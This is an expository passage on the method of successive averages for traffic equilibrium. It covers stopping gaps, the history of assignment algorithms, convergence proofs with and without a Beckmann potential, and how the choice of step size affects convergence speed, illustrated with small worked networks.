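*Linearly Solvable Mean-Field Traffic Routing Games* (2019) presents fictitious play as a description of commuters who adjust their routes from day to day based on past experience. If the fifty travellers all chose each morning the road that would be fastest in the average traffic so far, they would all take Route A on the first day, Route B on the second, and so on. Their journeys would last 60, 70, 60, 70 and 60 minutes, an average of 64. The average flow over the five days is the equilibrium, in which everyone would need 40 minutes, but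 the traffic on each day is far from it. The procedure can also describe a population in which only one traveller in k + 1 reconsiders on day k while the others keep their routes. Then x_k is the real traffic, but travellers must reconsider less and less often.

Hadikhanloo and colleagues also study a learning rule that responds to average journey times instead of average traffic. The two rules agree when each road's journey time is a straight-line function of its load, but they can differ otherwise. For example, if a road takes x² minutes at load x and its load alternates daily between 50 and 0, the average journey time is 1,250 minutes, while the journey time at the average load of 25 is only 625 minutes.

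### When to stop

The last column of the table shows each flow's excess cost over the cheapest routes at current costs. In terms of links it is

E(x_k) = sum, over the links e, of c_e · (load in x_k − load in y_k)

with each cost c_e taken at the load in x_k. The method has already computed everything in this formula by the end of step 3. The excess cost adds up, over all travellers, the difference between the cost of their own route and the cheapest alternative. No one's difference can be negative, so the sum is zero only if everybody is on a cheapest route, which is Wardrop's condition.

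An excess of 250 minutes is large for fifty people but negligible for a city, so planners scale it. The relative gap divides the excess by the total time travellers would spend if every trip took as long as the quickest route does at current flows. It is 200% at the first step and 250/1,750, or 14%, at (25, 25). The average excess cost divides the excess by the number of travellers instead, which gives 5 minutes each at (25, 25). Boyles and colleagues find it easier to interpret because it is a time. They also define a maximum excess cost, the most that anyone could save, which here is the 10 minutes by which Route B is slower. This maximum is often hundreds of times the average or more, and computing it requires the flow on each route, which the method of successive averages does not store.

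The flow can change very little from one step to the next while still being far from equilibrium, because the method moves at most 1/(k + 1) of the traffic at step k. Suppose that Route B used to take 50 + x minutes, so that at equilibrium 45 travellers took Route A, 5 took Route B, and both routes took 55 minutes. A road scheme then cuts Route B's time to 20 + x minutes, and a planner restarts the method from the old flow but leaves the step counter at 1,000. Route A still takes 55 minutes but Route B now takes 25, so the relative gap is 108%. The next step, however, moves only 0.045 of a traveller, so a planner who stops when flows change by less than 0.1 would accept the old flow as the new equilibrium. If the planner keeps going, the load on Route A takes another 500 steps to fall to its equilibrium value of 30.

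Boyles and colleagues raise the same objection more generally, noting that a flow may stop changing because it is near the equilibrium, or because the algorithm is stuck or the program has a bug. Multiplying the change by k + 1 undoes the shrinking but does not help, because the best response stays far from the current flow even when that flow is almost right. At (30.001, 19.999), everyone's best response is Route B, which would mean moving about 30 travellers. The excess cost is only 0.06 minutes, because the two routes differ by 0.002 minutes.

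Software packages do not all mean the same thing by "relative gap". Another version uses the Beckmann potential, whose minimum is at the equilibrium. When no cost falls with load, the potential is convex and lies above its tangent at any flow, and it follows that

potential at x_k − E(x_k) ≤ lowest possible potential

So the excess cost limits how far the potential can still fall. At (25, 25) the potential is 1,375 and the excess cost is 250, so the minimum is at least 1,125; it is actually 1,350. This version of the gap divides the difference between the current potential and the lower bound by the lower bound. Here that gives 250/1,125, or 22%, compared with 14% by the first definition. At the first step the lower bound is −250, so the ratio is meaningless. Some programs use the best lower bound found so far, because the bound can get worse from one step to the next. Boyles and colleagues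 warn that algorithms also calculate their bounds differently, which makes these gaps hard to compare between programs.

How small the gap should be depends on what the planner wants to know. Boyles and colleagues report that, in a study of the Philadelphia network, freeway traffic stopped changing noticeably once the relative gap reached one in ten thousand. Patil, Ross and Boyles compared more networks in 2021 and found that total travel time also settled at about one in ten thousand, but traffic on typical links settled only at one in a hundred thousand and route flows at one in a million. In the two-route example, a gap of one in ten thousand means that Route A has about 0.003 of a traveller too many and the journey times differ by less than half a second.

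### A network with seven links

Boyles and colleagues also run the method on a slightly larger network. Five thousand vehicles travel between one pair of points and ten thousand between another. Each pair has a direct road and a three-link detour, and the two detours share their middle link. A link carrying x vehicles takes 10 + x/100 minutes. On empty roads the direct journeys take 10 minutes and the detours 30, so at first everyone goes direct, and the journeys take 60 and 110 minutes. The empty detours still take only 30 minutes, so the method moves half of each group onto them. The middle link then carries 7,500 vehicles, and the detours take 155 and 205 minutes.

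Over the first six iterations, the average excess cost is about 63, 68, 23, 9, 3 and 4 minutes. It reaches 1 minute after 11 iterations, 0.1 after 63 and 0.01 after 332, so each tenfold reduction multiplies the number of iterations by more than five. An excess of 0.01 minutes is about 0.6 seconds per vehicle on journeys that average 80 minutes, a relative gap of just over one in ten thousand. A network with seven links therefore needs more than three hundred iterations to come close to the loosest of the standards for city models.

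Algebra solves this case directly, because we can correctly guess that all four routes carry traffic. Equating the travel times on each pair of routes gives two equations, which put 267 of the 5,000 vehicles and 1,933 of the 10,000 on the detours, with journeys of 57.3 and 90.7 minutes. The method of successive averages takes longer to get there, partly because of the averaging. The second of its best responses sends all 5,000 vehicles of the smaller group on the detour, and counts as much in the average as any later response. The method can only dilute it by adding responses that send the group along the direct road, and it does not send the group on the detour again until about step 20, when the average number there has fallen to around 250. Boyles and colleagues point out that the best response stayed the same for several early steps in a row, so the method could safely have moved more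 traffic than its fixed schedule allowed. The Frank-Wolfe method avoids this problem by choosing the step size from the current state.

### Where the method came from

Two lines of work introduced averaging with shrinking steps in 1951. One was Brown and Robinson's work on games. In the other, Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published a way to find the point where a function reaches a given value when every measurement of it contains random error. Their method moves the estimate less with each new measurement, so the errors average out.

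In the same year, the project that led to Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's book began in Chicago. The three formulated the equilibrium problem but proposed no algorithm for it in the book. Boyce and colleagues report from interviews in 1998 and 1999 that they knew one was needed but thought the computers of the day too primitive. *Insights into the Why, How and When of the Traffic Network Equilibrium* (Boyce, 2005) describes a 1953 paper of theirs that ends with an outline of a solution method. *Traffic Quarterly* promptly rejected the paper.

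Meanwhile, planners were starting to compute traffic flows without the theory. J. Douglas Carroll directed a transportation study in Detroit from 1953 to 1955 and then a larger one in Chicago, where Morton Schneider devised a computer method that assigned trips to the shortest routes. By 1959, Carroll could report that first-generation mainframes were solving what Boyce and colleagues call a crude analogue of the equilibrium problem. The computers used shortest-route methods that Edward Moore had published in 1957.

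Assigning traffic only by shortest route ignores congestion, so engineers used "capacity restraint", in which they raised the travel times on overloaded roads and assigned the traffic again. The Highway Research Board's *Traffic assignment* (1963) includes a paper by Robert Smock that compares a procedure of this kind with others and one by Walter Mosher that proposes an algorithm. Sheffi's *Urban Transportation Networks* (1985) calls capacity restraint a heuristic, a rule of thumb without a guarantee.

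In 1967 Joyce Almond published an algorithm for the equilibrium itself, but only for very simple networks. Two years later Dafermos and Sparrow gave algorithms for networks of any shape and proved that they converge. They also gave a separate treatment of networks simple enough for a closed formula. In 1975 LeBlanc and colleagues applied the 1956 Frank-Wolfe method to the problem, and that method became the usual choice in planning software.

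According to IISc, planners widely used the method of successive averages before Powell and Sheffi proved in 1982 that it converges. Sheffi's textbook, published three years later, presents it mainly as a way to compute a stochastic user equilibrium, in which travellers choose with random errors.

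## Why does the averaging converge?

Each best response in the two-route example puts everyone on one road, but the average of these flows approaches the equilibrium. If the Beckmann potential exists and is convex, a few lines of algebra prove this and bound the error after any number of steps. If roads slow each other asymmetrically, the potential may not exist, and the proof is longer and uses a continuous-time version of the method.

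### What one step does to the potential

Suppose that the cost of each link depends only on its own load and never falls as the load rises. As shown in the existence proof, when a small group switches routes, the potential changes by about the group's size times the difference in cost between the two routes. One step of the method moves a share s of all the traffic to the cheapest routes, which amounts to many such switches at once. The cost differences, summed over all the traffic that moves, equal s times the excess cost E, so the potential falls by about s · E.

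The real saving is smaller, because the roads that people join get slower and the roads they leave get faster. This correction is roughly the number of people who move times the change in cost that they cause. Both are proportional to s, so the correction is proportional to s². In symbols,

Φ(x + s · (y − x)) ≤ Φ(x) − s · E(x) + C · s²/2

where Φ is the potential, y is the best response to x, and C is a fixed number. Freund and Grigas (2014), in *New Analysis and Results for the Frank-Wolfe Method*, call C the curvature constant. It is the smallest number that makes an inequality of this kind true for every pair of feasible flows and every s between 0 and 1. It never exceeds the steepest slope of any cost function times the squared distance between the two feasible flows that lie farthest apart. In the two-route example the slopes are 1, and the flows (50, 0) and (0, 50) differ by 50 on each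 route, so C is 50² + 50² = 5,000.

With these two roads, the potential exceeds its minimum of 1,350 by exactly the square of the difference between Route A's load and 30. A step lowers the potential by the number of people who move times the difference between the two journey times, then raises it by the square of the number who move:

| Step k | Travellers on Route A | Potential above its minimum | Travellers who move | Difference in minutes | Change in the potential |
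|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 400 | 25 | 40 | −1,000 + 625 = −375 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 8.3 | 10 | −83.3 + 69.4 = −13.9 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 11.1 | 8.3 | 6.7 | −55.6 + 69.4 = +13.9 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 10 | −50 + 25 = −25 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | any | 0 | 0 if the flow stays |

The third step raises the potential because the number of people who move is greater than the difference in journey times in minutes, so the flow overshoots. A proof therefore cannot rely on the potential falling at every step.

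### Adding up the steps

Write h_k for the distance of the potential from its minimum at step k. Because the potential is convex, h_k is never larger than the excess cost, which is the fact behind the lower bounds that planners use as a stopping test. We can therefore put h_k in place of E in the inequality for one step. With s = 1/(k + 1), this gives

h_(k+1) ≤ (1 − 1/(k + 1)) · h_k + C/(2(k + 1)²)

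Multiplying by k + 1 turns this into

(k + 1) · h_(k+1) ≤ k · h_k + C/(2(k + 1))

So the product k · h_k grows by at most C/(2(k + 1)) from one step to the next. Adding up all the steps so far gives

k · h_k ≤ h_1 + (C/2) · (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) ≤ h_1 + (C/2) · ln k

If the first flow is the best response to some feasible flow, it is the result of a full step with s = 1, and the inequality for one step gives h_1 ≤ C/2. Dividing by k then yields

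h_k ≤ C · (1 + ln k)/(2k)

The logarithm grows slowly enough that the right side goes to zero, so the potential approaches its minimum. Freund and Grigas derive this bound for simple averaging from a general formula for any sequence of step sizes.

The first flow is usually the best response to empty roads. Empty roads serve no demand, so they are not a feasible flow, but this makes little difference because we can keep h_1 in the formula, where its contribution shrinks like 1/k. In the two-route example h_1 is 400, far below C/2 = 2,500, so the bound holds unchanged. The bound is 140 at step 100, 20 at step 1,000 and 2.6 at step 10,000, although the true distance is already below 0.1 at step 100.

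A planner can compute the gap between the current potential and the best lower bound found so far. The same bound holds for this gap, because the algebra still works if that lower bound replaces the true minimum. At step 4 of the two-route example, the best lower bound is 1,139, from step 3, so a planner knows that the potential is at most 236 above its minimum, although it is only 25 above.

Wardrop's condition concerns the excess cost, so we also want to know that this becomes small. As the potential approaches its minimum, the flow approaches the set of equilibria, and because costs are continuous, the excess cost goes to zero. Freund and Grigas add a rate by looking at the second half of a run. The steps from about k/2 to k always add up to at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If the excess cost had stayed above some level throughout, the potential would have had to fall by at least 0.69 times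 that level, apart from the corrections. But halfway through the run it has only a short distance left to fall. The smallest excess cost seen up to step k is therefore at most

(3/4) · C · (2.3 + 2 ln k)/(k − 1)

This guarantee applies only to the best flow found so far. The latest flow may have a higher excess cost, as it does at step 4 of the two-route example.

### Which step sizes work

Nothing in the proof depends much on the particular steps 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. For any steps s_k, the potential satisfies

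h_(k+1) ≤ (1 − s_k) · h_k + C · s_k²/2

and two conditions are enough to bring h_k to zero.

The steps must add up to infinity, because otherwise the flow may stop before it reaches the equilibrium. Suppose the steps are 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on, starting with all fifty travellers on Route A. Even if every step moves people to Route B, the share left on Route A is 8/9 · 15/16 · 24/25 · …, which never falls below two thirds. The load on Route A therefore approaches 33.3 travellers, and the journey times approach 43.3 minutes on Route A and 36.7 on Route B. Route B remains the best response at every step, but the steps are too small to reach the equilibrium.

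The steps must also shrink to zero. With a fixed step s, the inequality forces h_k down only until the saving and the correction balance, at h_k = C · s/2. Freund and Grigas give the exact version, in which the effect of the starting point is multiplied by 1 − s at every step and the potential ends no more than about C · s/2 above its minimum. In the two-route example, a fixed step of a tenth takes the load on Route A from 50 to 29.5 in five steps, but the load then keeps moving between 27 and 32. With a fixed step of a hundredth, the load takes 51 steps to get below 30 but then stays between 29.7 and 30.2. A smaller fixed step takes longer to get near the equilibrium but stays closer to it, and shrinking steps combine the early speed of large steps with the final accuracy of small ones.

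Many convergence theorems add a third condition, that the squares of the steps have a finite sum. For 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the squares add up to about 0.64. The condition makes the proof short. All the corrections together then come to a finite number, and adding up the inequality for one step over the whole run gives

sum of s_k · E(x_k) ≤ h_1 + (C/2) · sum of s_k²

The right side is finite and the step sizes add up to infinity, so the excess cost must come arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often.

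But the condition is stronger than necessary. As long as h_k is above some tolerance, say 1, so is the excess cost. Once the steps are below 1/C, the correction is at most s_k/2, so every step lowers the potential by at least s_k/2. The remaining steps add up to infinity, so the potential cannot keep falling this way, and h_k must drop below 1. After that, a single step can raise h_k by at most C · s_k²/2, which is tiny, and if h_k goes above 1 the descent begins again. The same argument works for any other tolerance. For example, steps of 1/√2, 1/√3, 1/√4 and so on violate the condition, because the sum of their squares is infinite, but they still bring the load on Route A to within about 0.3 of the equilibrium after 10,000 steps.

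The argument only requires the correction to shrink faster than the step, which continuous costs guarantee, so it works even without a finite C. For example, if the cost of a road rises with the square root of its load, the slope of the cost is infinite when the road is empty, and no finite C exists. The cost is still continuous, so the argument holds.

Errors in the best response also do little harm. Suppose a quick approximate search finds routes that cost δ more in total than the cheapest ones. Each step then adds an error of s_k · δ to the inequality, but it also multiplies the errors from earlier steps by 1 − s_k. Freund and Grigas show that the errors therefore do not accumulate, whatever the step sizes, and the potential ends within about δ of its minimum.

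### The proofs in the traffic literature

Transport researchers first proved convergence for models in which calculating the best step size took a great deal of computation. The Frank-Wolfe method chooses each step by finding the point between the current flow and the best response where the potential is lowest. In some equilibrium models, a computer can evaluate the function to be minimised only by listing all the routes in the network, which is impractical for a city. Predetermined steps avoid this because the method never evaluates the function. Powell and Sheffi (1982), in *The Convergence of Equilibrium Algorithms with Predetermined Step Sizes*, proved that the method converges if each step moves the flow in a direction in which the function decreases, the function has continuous first and second derivatives, and the steps add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

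Mounce and Carey (2015), in *On the convergence of the method of successive averages*, drop the second derivatives and the condition on the squares. They use the argument with the tolerance but move traffic differently. Traffic on each route shifts towards every quicker route, in proportion to the traffic on the slower route times the difference in travel time. With 25 travellers on each of the two roads and a difference of ten minutes, the product is 250, so a step length of 0.01 moves 2.5 travellers.

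The proof replaces the Beckmann potential with a function that Smith introduced in 1984. It adds up, over all pairs of routes between the same two points, the traffic on the costlier route times the square of the difference in cost. At (25, 25) this is 25 · 10² = 2,500, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. The function decreases under these shifts whenever costs are monotone and continuously differentiable, so the proof also covers roads that delay each other asymmetrically. With a fixed step, the flow eventually stays close to the equilibrium, and the smaller the step, the closer it stays. If the steps shrink to zero and add up to infinity, the flow converges.

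The proof has a gap for the ordinary method of successive averages, the case where planners would most like to use it. This method sends traffic only to the lowest-cost route. When Mounce and Carey compare each route only with the lowest-cost one, Smith's function also decreases in that direction, as long as no other route ties for lowest cost. But they describe a five-route network, with two routes tied for lowest cost, in which the function can increase. They consider exact ties unlikely in practice and add that the decrease may be small when routes have very similar costs. However, all the routes in use have equal costs at an equilibrium, so near-ties become normal as the flow approaches it.

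Their computer experiments show that a proof of convergence is a poor guide to speed. On a 76-link test network of Sioux Falls, gradual shifting with step sizes that shrink like 1/n needed 18,864 iterations to reach a gap of 0.1%. For about the first 2,250, the steps were too large for the flow to improve. A small fixed step needed 1,858 iterations, and the ordinary method, which the theorem does not fully cover, needed 108.

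The theorem also does not apply to models that follow queues minute by minute. Suppose a bottleneck is exactly at capacity. Any extra traffic starts a queue that keeps growing, but with slightly less traffic, a small addition causes no delay. The slope of the cost therefore jumps at that point, so the cost is not continuously differentiable. Mounce and Carey stress that this does not prove the method fails in such models.

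### When there is no potential

Chen, Kizilkale and Arcak (2024), in *Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities with Best Response Dynamics*, describe a small network without a potential. Three routes merge in pairs at three traffic lights, and each light gives priority to the side road, so a car from the side road delays the main road three times as much as a car on the main road delays the side road. The total traffic is 1. If u, v and w are the amounts on Routes 1, 2 and 3, the costs are

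Route 1: 2u + 3v + w
Route 2: u + 2v + 3w
Route 3: 3u + v + 2w

If everyone is on Route 1, Route 2 costs 1 less, and the difference stays at 1 while all the traffic moves there. Route 3 then costs 1 less than Route 2, and once everyone has moved to Route 3, Route 1 costs 1 less than Route 3. These costs have no potential, because a potential would fall by 1 during each move and be 3 lower after the third, when the flow is the same as at the start. The only equilibrium is an equal split, where every route costs 2. The costs are monotone but not strictly monotone, because for any two flows, the products of each route's change in cost and change in flow sum to zero.

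To prove convergence without a potential, it helps to let the steps become infinitely small. Instead of moving a share of the traffic to the best response at each step, let the flow move towards it continuously:

dx/dt = y − x

where y is the best response to the current flow x. This is the best-response flow. It describes a large population in which each person reconsiders at random times and then picks the option that is best at that moment. In the two-route example, starting with everyone on Route A, the load there is 50e^(−t) until it reaches 30 at t = 0.51. From then on it stays at 30, because as soon as it moved to either side, people would switch back. When several routes tie for cheapest, the rule requires only that the flow move towards one of the best responses.

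The excess cost E, the sum of c_e · (x_e − y_e) over the links e, decreases along this flow. E can change because the traffic x moves, because the costs c change, or because the best response y changes.

- Moving the traffic towards y at fixed costs changes E at the rate −E, since that would eliminate the whole excess at t = 1 if the rate stayed constant.
- The changes in cost contribute the sum of dc_e/dt · (x_e − y_e). Because dx_e/dt is y_e − x_e, this equals minus the sum of dc_e/dt · dx_e/dt, which is zero or negative if costs are monotone.
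- A change in the best response contributes nothing to first order, because y already has the lowest total cost at current costs, and near a minimum small changes make almost no difference.

Together these give

dE/dt ≤ −E

and therefore E(t) ≤ e^(−t) · E(0). The excess cost falls by at least 63% in each unit of time, whatever the network looks like. In the two-route example with x travellers on Route A and x above 30, the excess cost is 2x² − 60x and changes at the rate −E − 2x², so it falls even faster than the bound. At the traffic lights the second contribution is exactly zero, and the excess cost falls precisely like e^(−t) while the flow spirals in towards the equal split.

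This calculation requires continuously differentiable costs. The excess cost can have a kink where the best route changes, so Chen and colleagues use a generalised derivative to show that the inequality holds at almost all times, which is enough. The proof works for any compact convex set of flows. The flow still converges when they limit the traffic on one link and the delay on two others.

They also examined what happens if people respond to slightly wrong costs. If costs are strongly monotone, a bounded, smoothly varying error keeps the flow within a distance of the equilibrium that depends on the error's size and rate of change. If both fade to zero, the flow converges to the true equilibrium. In games with a potential, the potential decreases along the best-response flow at a rate equal to the excess cost. Hadikhanloo and colleagues use this to give a second proof of convergence for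 these games.

### From the flow back to the steps

Because a computer works in discrete steps, the excess cost can increase from one step to the next. The run below applies the method of successive averages to the network with traffic lights, starting with all the traffic on Route 1. When routes tie, the program keeps the last route it selected.

| Step | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Excess cost |
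|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 19 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 31 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 976 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Between steps 3 and 4 the excess cost rises from 0.33 to 0.50. To see why, we can repeat the calculation for the flow with a step of size s. For monotone costs it gives

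E(x_(k+1)) ≤ (1 − s) · E(x_k) + sum, over the links e, of (change in c_e) · (load in y_k − load in y_(k+1))

The first term is the same reduction as before. The second term, the error, is new and is zero as long as the best response stays the same. If the best response changes, the costs have moved by an amount proportional to s, but the old and new best responses may differ by the whole demand, however small the step. The error is then proportional to s and as large as the reduction, whereas in the proof with the potential it was proportional to s². At step 3, where s is 1/4, the reduction and the error are both 0.25. In this run the best response changes less and less often, at intervals of 3, 6, 9, 12 steps and so on, but the inequality alone doesn't guarantee this.

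*Convergence of the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Hough, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing the whole run with the continuous flow.

1. Place the flows x_1, x_2, x_3 and so on along a time axis, with a distance between neighbours equal to the step that separates them, and join them with straight lines. The steps add up to infinity, so the resulting curve goes on forever. Step 976 is at time 6.5.
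2. Between x_k and x_(k+1) the curve moves exactly towards the best response to x_k. The best-response flow would move towards the best response to the point where the curve currently is. That point is never farther from x_k than the step times the largest distance between two feasible flows, so the discrepancy vanishes as the steps shrink.
3. A curve like this, which follows the rule with errors that vanish, is a "perturbed solution". Consider its limit points, the flows to which it returns arbitrarily closely at arbitrarily late times. By a theorem that Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin proved in 2005, an exact solution of the best-response flow runs through each limit point, extends infinitely far into the past and the future, and consists entirely of limit points.
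4. Take a limit point z and go back along its exact solution by a time T. The excess cost there was at most M, the largest excess cost of any feasible flow. Since it has decreased at least like e^(−t) ever since, the excess cost of z is at most e^(−T) · M. This is true for every T, so it must be zero, and z is an equilibrium.

The distance between x_k and the set of equilibria therefore goes to zero, and so does the excess cost. The proof depends on the third step, which requires only that the curve always moves towards an exact best response to some nearby flow. Successive best responses need not be close to each other.

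The theorem requires monotone, continuously differentiable costs, a compact convex set of flows, and step sizes that shrink to zero and add up to infinity. The squares of the step sizes need not have a finite sum. If there are several equilibria, the theorem does not guarantee that the flow converges to a single one. If costs are strongly monotone, the equilibrium is unique and the flow converges to it. The theorem also includes Julia Robinson's 1951 result on fictitious play as a special case, because the costs in a two-player zero-sum game are only just monotone, as in the traffic-light example.

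This settled a question that Hammond (1984) left open in the MIT doctoral thesis *Solving Asymmetric Variational Inequality Problems and Systems of Equations*. Hammond conjectured that averaging best responses with steps of 1/k finds the equilibrium whenever costs are strongly monotone and the feasible set is a polytope, a set with corners and flat sides. Feasible traffic flows always form such a set. Hammond proved convergence only for sets whose boundary curves everywhere, and only if no feasible flow has zero cost on every link, and thought these conditions too restrictive. A small change in costs moves the best response only slightly on a curved set, but can move it from one corner to another on a polytope. For example, when the load on Route A goes from 29.999 to 30.001, the best response changes from (50, 0) to (0, 50).

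The jumps no longer prevent convergence, but because of them Hough gives no rate. Hough derives rates only for sets with curved boundaries. The continuous flow would reduce the excess cost at the traffic lights to about 0.0016 by time 6.5, but with the real method it is still 0.027 at step 976.

Hadikhanloo and colleagues had used the same approach five years earlier. They proved that the method, in the form of fictitious play, converges to the set of equilibria when a single population chooses from a finite list of options with monotone costs. Their proof also compares the method with the best-response flow and relies on the theorem of Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin. They state in their closing remarks that the results extend to any compact convex set and to several populations, which would include a city with many starting points and destinations. Read literally, this remark implies Hammond's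 conjecture for continuously differentiable costs, but they do not write out the proof or mention Hammond. Hough does not cite them and writes that, to the best of the author's knowledge, the conjecture had remained open.

Long before either proof, planners had computed equilibria for roads that slow each other asymmetrically, usually with other methods. One of these methods repeatedly solves simplified problems without interactions between links. Patil mentions a 1988 study by Mahmassani and Mouskos that tested it on three networks, including the Texas highway network, and found that it converged even where the conditions that guaranteed convergence did not hold.

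## How fast does it converge, and which methods are faster?

The method of successive averages gets near an equilibrium quickly and then improves slowly. When the Beckmann potential is convex, after k steps the potential is within C · (1 + ln k)/(2k) of its minimum. This bound is ten times smaller at about step 1,480 than at step 100, at about step 13,300 than at step 1,000, and at about step 125,000 than at step 10,000, so each extra decimal place takes 12 to 15 times as many steps.

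The two-route example converges faster than this bound guarantees. If the computer breaks ties in favour of Route A, the amount by which Route A's load exceeds 30, multiplied by k, repeats the cycle 20, −10, 10, −20, 0, so the load is never more than 20/k travellers off. The potential exceeds its minimum by the square of this error, so reducing that excess tenfold takes only about three times as many steps. But planners look at the excess cost, which is roughly proportional to the error itself. For large k the relative gap can be as high as 0.6/k, so even this two-route network needs about 6,000 steps to keep the gap below one in ten thousand.

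### Why progress slows

The method can only move towards all-or-nothing assignments, which are corners of the set of feasible flows. An equilibrium that uses several routes between the same two points is not a corner, so the method approaches it in a zigzag.

The network with seven links shows the effect. At equilibrium, 267 of the 5,000 vehicles in the smaller group and 1,933 of the 10,000 in the larger group take the detours. Suppose that everyone starts on the direct roads and that each step moves the best possible share of traffic. The first step puts 792 of the smaller group's vehicles on their detour, and after the next three steps, 766, 693 and 678 remain there. Meanwhile, the larger group's best response flips between the detour and the direct road. The larger group is already near its equilibrium and a big step would carry it too far, so the steps stay small and the smaller group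 hardly moves.

Simple averaging also gives old best responses as much weight as new ones, so at step 100 the response to empty roads still makes up 1% of the flow. Some of this old flow could not occur at equilibrium. Boyles and colleagues describe a network in which the quickest route from point 1 to point 4 goes through 2 and then 3 at one step, and through 3 and then 2 at the next. After averaging, some traffic drives from 2 to 3 and some from 3 to 2, although quickest routes for the same trip cannot include both directions. Later steps reduce this traffic but never remove it, unless a step moves all traffic onto the new best response.

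### Step sizes fixed in advance

One remedy is to give recent best responses more weight. The step size ℓ/(k + ℓ) does this when ℓ is greater than 1, and ℓ = 1 is the ordinary method. With ℓ = 2, the weight of each best response is proportional to its position in the sequence, so at step 100 the first one makes up 0.02% of the flow instead of 1%.

The logarithm in the bound also disappears. Write h_k again for the distance of the potential from its minimum. Putting s = 2/(k + 2) into the inequality for one step and multiplying by (k + 1)(k + 2) gives

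(k + 1)(k + 2) · h_(k+1) ≤ k(k + 1) · h_k + 2C

The product k(k + 1) · h_k grows by at most 2C per step, and therefore

h_k ≤ 2C/(k + 1)

Making the bound ten times smaller now takes ten times as many steps. In the two-route example, the bound at step 10,000 is 1.0, compared with 2.6 for simple averaging.

A rule with a better bound does not always perform better on a particular network. With ℓ = 2, the loads on Route A are 50, 16.7, 33.3, 20 and 30, so this rule also reaches the equilibrium at the fifth flow. If the run continues, the next load is 35.7, compared with 33.3 under simple averaging, because the latest response has more weight and the flow overshoots further. On the seven-link network, the first six flows have average excess costs of 63, 136, 23, 3, 12 and 20 minutes, and simple averaging has lower excess costs at the fifth and sixth.

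Larger values of ℓ help most when the best response stops changing. Suppose only eight travellers make the trip, and they all start on Route B because Route A is closed. Once Route A reopens, it is the best response at every step. Simple averaging leaves 8/k travellers on Route B at step k, while ℓ = 2 leaves 16/(k(k + 1)). At step 100, these are 0.08 and 0.0016 of a traveller. In general, the remainder shrinks like 1/k^ℓ, so no fixed ℓ is best because a larger one would converge faster.

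Wirth, Peña and Pokutta (2025), in *Adaptive Open-Loop Step-Sizes for Accelerated Convergence Rates of the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm*, let ℓ grow slowly during the run:

s_k = (2 + ln(k + 1)) / (k + 2 + ln(k + 1))

This corresponds to ℓ = 6.6 at step 100 and ℓ = 11.2 at step 10,000. They proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the rule is at least as fast as every fixed ℓ of 2 or more. Its speed depends on the correction, the amount by which a step's real saving falls short of s times the excess cost. With eight travellers, the correction shrinks along with the excess cost, and the error falls faster than any fixed power of 1/k. With fifty travellers, the best response stays far from the flow, so the correction does not shrink in this way. The error in the potential still falls like 1/k², apart from logarithms, because the excess cost is large compared with the potential that remains to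 be saved.

Two other adjustments reduce the weight of old responses. A self-regulated rule uses the step 1/β and increases β after every step, by more than 1 if the excess cost has just risen and by less than 1 if it has fallen. If the increases lie between two fixed positive numbers, the steps shrink to zero and add up to infinity, so the earlier proof of convergence still applies, though it doesn't give a faster rate. The second adjustment, restarting, sets the step counter back. If a planner resets it from 100 to 50, the flow at that moment makes up half of the average after 50 more steps, instead of two thirds. After a full reset to 1, the next step moves half of the traffic, even if the flow was almost right. Full resets have to stop eventually, because otherwise the steps do not shrink to zero.

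Gallo and Marinelli (2020), in *A methodology for increasing convergence speed of traffic assignment algorithms*, modified the 1/k sequence of step sizes and compared it with the original on a small network and two real-scale ones. The modified sequence cut computing time by up to 79%. They intended it for road network design, which may require finding the equilibrium thousands of times.

### Choosing the step from the current flow

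The Frank-Wolfe step, which lowers the potential most, ends at the point on the line between the flow x and the best response y where

sum, over the links e, of c_e(new load) · (y_e − x_e) = 0

At that point the old routes and the new ones have the same total cost. The computer finds this point by trial and error, which requires recalculating the link costs but not searching again for shortest routes.

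In the two-route example, the exact step from (50, 0) is 0.4, which leads to (30, 20). Boyles and colleagues halve the interval of possible steps five times and get 0.39, which leaves 30.47 travellers on Route A and a relative gap of 0.014. Simple averaging has a gap of 0.143 after one step. On the seven-link network, their first Frank-Wolfe step reduces the average excess cost from 63 minutes to 2.7, while the first averaging step raises it to 68.

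Over many iterations, step sizes fixed in advance can converge faster than choosing the best step each time. *Improved algorithms and novel applications of the FrankWolfe.jl library* (Besançon, Designolle and colleagues, 2025) cites a lower bound that Philip Wolfe published in 1970. It applies if the potential curves upwards strongly enough and the equilibrium lies inside an edge or face of the feasible set, as it does when several routes stay in use. Under these conditions, the error in the potential generally falls hardly faster than 1/k with the best step at every iteration, where k is the number of iterations, while step sizes fixed in advance can reach 1/k².

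| Step size | Error in the potential after k steps | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(k + 1) | at most of order (1 + ln k)/k | convex potential, finite C |
| 2/(k + 2) | at most of order 1/k | the same |
| ℓ/(k + ℓ), ℓ at least 2 | about 1/k² | strongly curved potential, several routes in use |
| ℓ/(k + ℓ), ℓ at least 2 | 1/k^ℓ | correction at most proportional to the excess cost |
| ℓ growing like ln k | as good as any fixed ℓ, apart from logarithms | either of the last two |
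| Best step each time | 1/k, and generally hardly better if several routes are in use | convex potential, finite C |

Conjugate Frank-Wolfe also changes the target. It mixes the new best response with the previous target, in a proportion that keeps the new step from undoing the last one's progress. In the seven-link network, the third target sends the whole smaller group along its direct road and 1,976 vehicles of the larger group along the detour. A step of 0.652 towards it ends exactly at the equilibrium. Boyles and colleagues warn that this is not typical. It happens because the costs are straight-line functions of flow, which makes the potential quadratic. Biconjugate Frank-Wolfe, which uses the last two directions, is faster still.

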